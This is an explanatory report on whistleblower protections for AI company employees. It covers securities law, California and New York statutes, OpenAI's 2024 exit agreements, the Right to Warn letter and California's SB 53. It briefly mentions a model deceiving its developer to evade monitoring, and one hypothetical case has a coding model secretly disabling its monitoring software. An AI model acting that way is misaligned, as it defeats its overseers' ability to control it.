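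This distinction matters most at private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private between 2020 and 2023, whereas Google's parent company, Alphabet, was listed. Private companies can also defraud the investors who buy their shares, but an employee who reported such a fraud only to a manager generally had no federal protection under either act, while an employee of a listed company could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

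When a company lists its shares on the stock market, federal protection therefore extends to employees who report fraud internally. The company must also tell investors much more about its business, which means more statements that an employee could show to be false. Listing doesn't extend protection to reports of a danger that the company has lawfully created and honestly described.

Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing contact with the SEC, already applies to private companies. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a company can break the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about legal representation. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can talk to them without the permission of the company's lawyers.

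In September 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. The SEC (2023) found that Monolith had made some departing employees give up any right to a whistleblower award. Taking away the financial reward broke the rule even without a ban on contacting the SEC, because it discouraged people from reporting. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and told former employees that they could still claim awards. Whistleblowers at OpenAI relied on the same rule when they complained to the SEC in 2024.

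### California and New York

Many leading AI companies are based in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers more than reports of fraud. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a local regulation or of almost any federal or state law. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and it forbids employers from retaliating against people they suspect have made a report or are about to make one.

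The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This is important for AI safety researchers, since an employer could otherwise argue that reporting a failed test was only part of the job. Employers that retaliate can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies.

However, the section doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaking the confidentiality of trade secrets. Details of how a company trains a model, or what its private tests found, could count as trade secrets, so an employee might reveal them while reporting a real violation.

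New York's law used to be narrower than California's. *New York’s Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021), by Proskauer, a law firm that defends employers, explains that the original 1984 law protected reports of a legal violation only if the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to the public, or was health care fraud. The amended law took effect on 26 January 2022. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the employee must reasonably believe either that a practice breaks the law or that it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

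The amended law is unusual because it can protect someone who warns about a legal activity. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. An employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger or a likely cover-up. Newspapers and social media users don't count as public bodies under the law.

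### Trade secrets and collective speech

Katyal writes that the secrecy of commercial algorithms is a central obstacle to holding their makers accountable. Courts have refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them. A company may also sue whistleblowers for revealing the secrets that prove their claims.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees limited immunity from liability under trade-secret law. They can reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't read. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff, or they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from those employees under the act.

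This immunity protects against lawsuits and prosecution, but not against being fired. It refers only to trade-secret law, so it doesn't clearly prevent a company from suing for breach of contract. It doesn't cover someone who posts the secret online, however serious the violation it reveals.

The National Labor Relations Act, by contrast, can protect employees who speak to the press or the public. It gives employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In the week that Gebru left Google, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, accused the company of illegally firing other workers who had been organising protests. Gebru had written to colleagues about how Google treated its staff, which the act covers, but she was a manager, and the act excludes supervisors.

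Employees can also lose this protection if they attack their employer's products without connecting the criticism to a dispute about their work. In 1949, during a dispute over their contract, technicians at a television station in North Carolina handed out leaflets that called its programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. The station fired them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because it found the technicians had been disloyal. AI employees who together publish a warning about a model could face the same objection unless they also raise a concern about their own working conditions, such as pressure to approve unfinished tests.

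### A dangerous but lawful release

Suppose that in 2023 an engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco tests a model due for release the following week and concludes that it would help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. No law requires the company to run such a test or to hold back the model, and the company hasn't lied to anyone about it. The engineer warns a manager, then confidentially sends the results to a federal health agency, and the company fires the engineer.

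Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect the engineer because the company isn't listed, and even if it were, the engineer's report doesn't allege fraud. Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 don't apply because the engineer hasn't told the SEC about a securities violation. California law covers reports to either the manager or the agency, but it requires a reason to believe that the company is breaking the law, and the engineer has none.

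If the test results are trade secrets, the company might also sue. The federal immunity wouldn't apply, because the engineer was reporting a danger to the agency, not a suspected violation of law. Labour law probably wouldn't help either, since the engineer acted alone and on behalf of the public, not colleagues.

An engineer in the company's New York office would have a much better case, because the engineer told the manager first, then went to a public body, and can point to a particular model, a test result and a release date. The company could still argue that the danger was too speculative to be "substantial and specific", especially if other experts thought the model added little to what was already available online. If the engineer had gone to a newspaper instead of the public body, the New York law would protect only the earlier warning to the manager.

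Now suppose the company had told investors it had completed its pathogen tests when it had skipped them. If the tests mattered to investors, this could be securities fraud, even though the model would be no more dangerous than before. Dodd-Frank would protect the engineer for reporting it to the SEC, and section 1102.5 would cover reports to the manager and the government. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover them too.

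### Why the laws protect reports of illegality

One reason for this gap is that when an employee reports a legal violation, a judge can compare what the employee saw with what the statute requires. Deciding whether a lawful product is too dangerous would require the judge to assess the technology and choose between experts. Lemoine's case shows how difficult this could be, since he was sincere, worked on the system and had pages of evidence, but nearly every expert disagreed with him.

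Companies constantly make lawful decisions that some of their staff consider reckless. Employers also worry that if any sincere fear about such a decision were enough for protection, an employee who lost an internal argument could turn it into a lawsuit. Limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct leaves elected lawmakers and regulators to decide which risks companies may take. In addition, an agency that receives a report of a lawful danger may have no power to act on it.

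The limit causes fewer problems in industries with detailed safety rules. The federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers also focuses on violations, but regulators have written so many rules about aircraft design, maintenance and crews that a serious hazard often breaks one of them. An airline mechanic who reports a danger can therefore usually report a violation too.

AI engineers had few such rules to cite. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes an early draft of the law that California passed that year to protect some AI whistleblowers. It describes a "regulatory vacuum" in the industry and argues that this makes insiders more important, because most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models without them. The lack of regulation also leaves insiders less protected, since section 1102.5 covers a report only if there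 is a law that the reported conduct could violate.

The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg describe the same limits in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Lawmakers could close the gap by writing more AI safety rules, so that some dangers become violations, or by protecting reports of danger directly, as New York does. More rules would give employees clearer standards but miss hazards that nobody foresaw. Direct protection can cover those hazards, but employees may not know whether their fears were specific enough to be protected until a court decides, after they have lost their jobs.

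## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

AI employees faced restrictive contracts as well as gaps in the law. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Over the next two months, current and former employees of AI companies demanded a right to warn the public, and anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts.

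### How the exit papers worked

Employees who left OpenAI received papers that included a release of legal claims against the company. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, had seen the agreement. She wrote that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

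Under a separation letter quoted by the blogger Hasnain, people with vested units (OpenAI's share-like form of equity) had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave people only seven days to accept the exit papers. The company was worth about $80 billion at the time, and equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, so refusing could cost someone millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

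The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. When a former employee said nothing about OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether that person was content or had signed the agreement. Job applicants and many current employees didn't know what OpenAI would ask of them when they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, although he stood to lose equity worth nearly $2 million. He wrote online that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks). He cited no decision or date that anyone could check. But because he hadn't signed, he was free to describe the choice OpenAI had given him, and journalists could confirm his account with documents.

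### OpenAI's reversal and its explanation

Vox published its first article on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. He apologised for the clause and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

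Vox then published company documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. This doesn't prove that he knew, since he may have signed without reading every clause. Kwon had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day condition in plain language.

The dispute over what Altman knew reached a court in April 2025, when 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his role in them. By then, Markov had joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

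OpenAI also emailed former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Outsiders couldn't tell whether everyone had received the email, because anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't mention it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterwards, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It compared the problem to that of websites that could receive secret government demands for customer data. Some used to state that they had never received one, so that they could warn users by deleting the statement. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so, and readers could draw conclusions about the rest. Silence is weak evidence about any one person, since many people who are free to speak don't want to discuss an old employer.

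### Sutskever and Leike resign

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the same week that Vox published its first article on the exit agreements. They co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and then supported his return. In a post on 14 May 2024, he announced that he was leaving, praised the company and wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He mentioned a new project but no disagreement. In a 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that before the 2023 vote he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct.

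Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. On 17 May he explained why in a thread on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

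The complaint about computing power was the easiest to check because OpenAI had made a public promise. In July 2023, it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. Fortune (2024) reported within days of Leike's thread that the superalignment team had not received what it was promised. In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to using at least 20% of its computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, a broader purpose than superalignment.

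Leike's claim about priorities was a judgement, and he cited no particular product or skipped test. Later reporting gave it some support. In a letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) summarised a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

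OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after the departures, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research. His thread revealed few details, but unlike Sutskever's post, it mentioned a promise that reporters could check against what had happened.

### Agreements at other companies

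Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. An AI safety commentator wrote in mid-2024 that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He said his evidence was private, and that he knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's. One of Anthropic's founders then acknowledged that some severance agreements had included these terms. He wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who raised safety concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, Anthropic publicly renounced these clauses in July 2024.

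Someone who turns down severance pay gives up extra money, whereas OpenAI's employees risked losing pay they had already earned. In both cases, employees who accepted the terms had to keep quiet about the company afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. Meta called the book false and defamatory.

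### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks of their systems than they had to tell anyone, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling the gap. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

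1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
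4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, TIME reported. The six who signed anonymously were all from OpenAI and included the four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Kokotajlo also signed, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline for employees.

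The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. For example, publishing a test that showed how to defeat a model's safeguards could help the people those safeguards were meant to stop. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors or foreign governments. Colleagues might also become less candid if they expected internal arguments to reach the press.

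The signatories had accepted part of this objection. They wrote that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. A company could therefore limit public disclosures by setting up an adequate process. But the letter didn't define "adequate" or "risk-related", so each employee would have to decide when the conditions were met, and the company would learn of that decision only after the disclosure.

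Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a different problem: the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. They could answer that their agreements forbade them from giving details. The letter was also mainly a proposal for new rules, which readers could judge without knowing any secrets, but readers couldn't tell whether the signatories knew of a serious hazard that the public didn't.

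### The complaint to the SEC

Anonymous whistleblowers made a narrower challenge to OpenAI's contracts, based on existing law. On 1 July 2024, they wrote to the SEC chair about a formal complaint they had filed with the agency. Grassley's office gave a copy of the letter to the Associated Press, and ABC News published the AP's report as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

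The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from obstructing contact with the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exception for reporting securities violations, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower awards. The SEC had penalised Monolith Resources the year before for requiring a similar waiver. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, presents the complaint as a defence of employees' right to report AI safety concerns to federal regulators.

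This theory had a practical advantage, because the whistleblowers didn't have to prove that any OpenAI model was dangerous. The SEC could decide the matter largely by reading the contracts. But the Right to Warn signatories wanted a right to warn the public, and even a complete victory would not have given anyone that right.

WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, as saying that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. On 1 August, Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of times employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities.

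According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), the SEC responded to the complaint, but it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. No outcome is publicly known. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former employees give up whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

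### What OpenAI's reporting policy promises

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. This version (OpenAI, 2024) banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, and allowed reports to government agencies. But it treated an AI safety concern as possible misconduct only if someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. If an employee thought a lawful product launch was too dangerous, the company would refer the concern to the team responsible for the launch decision.

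Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised this policy as too general and pointed out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute over a report.

OpenAI (2026) published a revised and much more detailed policy in January 2026. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance department now runs the hotline and can send questions to anonymous reporters. Employees can go to regulators, Congress or the California attorney general without telling OpenAI first.

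The policy still treats misconduct and safety concerns differently:

| | Report of misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, such as compliance or security | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Deadlines | OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, and normally gives an update within 30 days | None stated; the company tells the employee when the review ends |
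| Where it can go | Managers, or the board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety group, or the board's safety committee |

OpenAI states that a review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. This is reasonable, because an employee can lose an argument about risk without anyone having behaved badly. But if well-informed executives make a reckless decision, reviewers could conclude that the process had worked.

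OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague". An internal investigator needs much the same details as a regulator, although the hotline lets staff ask people who report anonymously for more information.

The policy gives little protection to people who speak to journalists. It lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, though an appendix describes limited exceptions under EU law. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its agreements still forbid unless the law protects the disclosure. It cited the importance of its technology to US national security.

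### Other companies' policies and how assessors rate them

Anthropic already had an internal process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In December 2025 it made the reporting policy public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group, had been campaigning since July for companies to publish these policies. AIWI pointed out that four of the six major AI companies it tracked still hadn't. The Information reported in one article that a company it didn't name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

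The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies from 0 to 10 on features such as reporting channels, protection from retaliation and how investigations work. The institute repeated the exercise in mid-2026:

| Company | What the public could read in mid-2026 | Score in late 2025 | Score in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety commitments | 4.7 | 5.7 |
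| Google | Code of conduct only | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Brief statements | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief statement | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are only a rough guide. The institute gives zero for any feature it has no information about, so a low score can mean a bad policy or one the company hasn't disclosed. It also counts companies' private answers to a survey, which is how Google scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a full policy. Some ratings are hard to explain. For example, OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0, even though its January 2026 policy describes such a channel.

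The detailed ratings also show how far companies had moved towards the Right to Warn principles. Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 for stating that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports. Google scored 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic and Meta 0 for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, a protection close to the fourth principle.

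Very little is known about how employees use these whistleblowing systems. No company in the index received points for measuring how well its system worked. AIWI's *AI Companies* found that none of the major AI companies published such results, whereas a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% released statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without figures, a lack of known complaints could mean that a company fixes problems early or that its employees are afraid to report them.

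AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies. Many didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected using it would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns on this issue and doesn't report how many people it interviewed, so its findings can't show how common these fears are.

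## California's law for AI whistleblowers, passed in 2025

AI companies can change their whistleblowing policies whenever they like, but a California law turned some of the promises in those policies into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the law concerns what companies that train the most powerful models must publish and report to the state. It also added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, which protects some of the employees who would know if a company broke those rules or created a catastrophic danger.

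### Which companies and employees it covers

The ban on retaliation in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must set up an anonymous reporting channel. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including fine-tuning and other training after the original run. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

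Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify, because many don't publish how much computing power they use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large. A comparison of AI safety laws updated that July (METR, 2026) also names Google and Anthropic among the companies that SB 53 and similar laws govern. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any changes to the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover.

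The law gives the most protection to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
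- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but it is unclear who else does. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

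### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which require large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Frontier developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

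Under these rules, a large developer breaks the law if it skips a test that its framework requires, so any employee in California who reports this is reporting a legal violation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees can also, for the first time, correct a company's misleading statements about its framework, though only by telling the authorities.

A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as the result of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

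- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion. In the whistleblower provisions, the dangerous model can be one that took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, as long as its developer has crossed that threshold with another model.

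The law would have helped the hypothetical engineer in San Francisco who warned in 2023 that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen. At a frontier developer in 2026, that engineer would probably be a covered employee, because testing for such risks was part of the job. The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to think the model could contribute to a disaster on the scale the law requires.

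### Who can receive the report

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

The law doesn't define "federal authority". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) and the Institute for Law & AI warn that the term might not include members of Congress. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies have to report their incidents there. An employee can still report a violation to the office under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, because the office is a government agency. But section 1107.1 doesn't protect an employee who tells the office about a danger that doesn't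 break any law.

Neither section protects statements to the press or on social media. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 has no explicit exception for emergencies, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have done nothing. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in urgent or grave cases, but they don't recommend this protection to American legislators because they consider it unprecedented in the US.

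SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from using confidentiality agreements to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Developers can still use these agreements to stop employees from giving the same information to a newspaper.

| What the employee does | Covered employee | Other employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
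| Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General | Protected by section 1107.1 | Not protected by either section |
| Reports a smaller danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General | Not protected by either section | Not protected by either section |
| Makes any of these disclosures to the press or on social media | Not protected by either section | Not protected by either section |

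### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

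This timetable makes it harder for managers to suppress a complaint. The directors should hear about it within three months, and an employee who gets several updates with no substance can take the matter to the Attorney General. Employees don't have to use the internal channel first.

All frontier developers must also inform covered employees of their rights. They can either display a notice in the workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send a written notice every year and make sure each covered employee acknowledges it.

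The law doesn't specify what makes a reporting process reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could put the process in the hands of its own lawyers, who have to protect the company, or an executive whom employees might want to report. It also warns that companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small safety team can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

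The standards of belief also differ. Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under that section if the company identified and fired them.

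### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The employee can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to stop a dismissal while the case continues. A judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The company can't suspend the order by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

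A court can order a company that loses to pay the employee's legal fees. The law is less clear about what else the employee can recover. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, notes that the new provisions don't mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects further lawsuits over what is available. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, Greenberg Traurig's advice to employers, says that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer.

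According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 left the state's penalty for retaliation at the existing maximum of $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold at which the law considers a developer "large". The law's penalty of up to $1 million applies when a large developer breaks the transparency rules, for instance by hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework. Firing an employee for reporting an incident doesn't trigger that penalty, so the main deterrent to retaliation is the employee's own lawsuit.

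It is also uncertain whether whistleblowers could recover lost equity. Ganz and Koch think employees probably could under existing case law, but they want AI whistleblower laws to guarantee it explicitly. They cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. They also note that foreign employees can lose their visas if a company fires them, and may then struggle to pursue a case in an American court. A California law can't solve that problem, because the federal government controls immigration.

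### Three cases

Suppose that a coding model at a large frontier developer in San Francisco secretly disables some of the software that monitors it, during ordinary work and not in a test. The safety team concludes that the model is now materially more likely to escape the company's control and cause a catastrophe. That makes it a critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt. Executives decide to keep it secret, and the 15-day deadline for telling the Office of Emergency Services passes.

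A safety evaluator, whose job is to assess such risks, reports the concealment to the Attorney General. Section 1107.1 protects this report because the evaluator is a covered employee, the company has violated SB 53 by missing the deadline, and the Attorney General is a permitted recipient. If the company fires the evaluator because of the report, the evaluator should win a lawsuit over the firing.

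Section 1107.1 can protect a covered employee's report even if the company hasn't broken the law. If the evaluator had gone to the Attorney General after five days, the company wouldn't yet have missed the deadline, but the section would still protect the report if the evaluator had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

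Now suppose the person who reports the concealment is a pretraining engineer, who works on the first and largest stage of training models and has no responsibility for safety incidents. The engineer is probably not a covered employee, so section 1107.1 doesn't apply. Section 1102.5 still applies because it protects any employee in California who reports a violation of state law to a government agency, and failing to report the incident on time is such a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who aren't covered.

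The engineer's position is weaker because the engineer would probably have had no protection for reporting the danger after five days, before the company had broken any law. The trade-secret exception in section 1102.5, which section 1107.1 lacks, could also matter if the report included technical details.

The engineer might not know whether the company had told the state about the incident, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The engineer would need only reasonable cause to believe that it hadn't. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

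In the third case, the evaluator posts on social media instead of contacting the Attorney General, saying that the company is not ready for what it is building and that people should be worried. Neither section protects the post, because the public isn't a permitted recipient. Sending the same statement to the Attorney General probably wouldn't have helped much either, because it doesn't describe a violation or a specific danger.

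If the evaluator resigned before posting, the company could no longer fire them, but it might still try to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. SB 53 overrides contracts that prevent protected reports, but this post isn't a protected report. The law also doesn't mention former employees, as New York's general whistleblower law does.

The evaluator could send a detailed report to the Attorney General and also publish a general warning, and the report would still be protected. If the company then fired the evaluator and blamed the warning, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them even without the report.

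### How the bill became narrower

California came close to adopting much broader protection. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The San Francisco Public Press reported that it would have protected almost everyone who worked on AI development, including contractors and advisers. The expert report Newsom requested after the veto also raised the question of whether to protect contractors.

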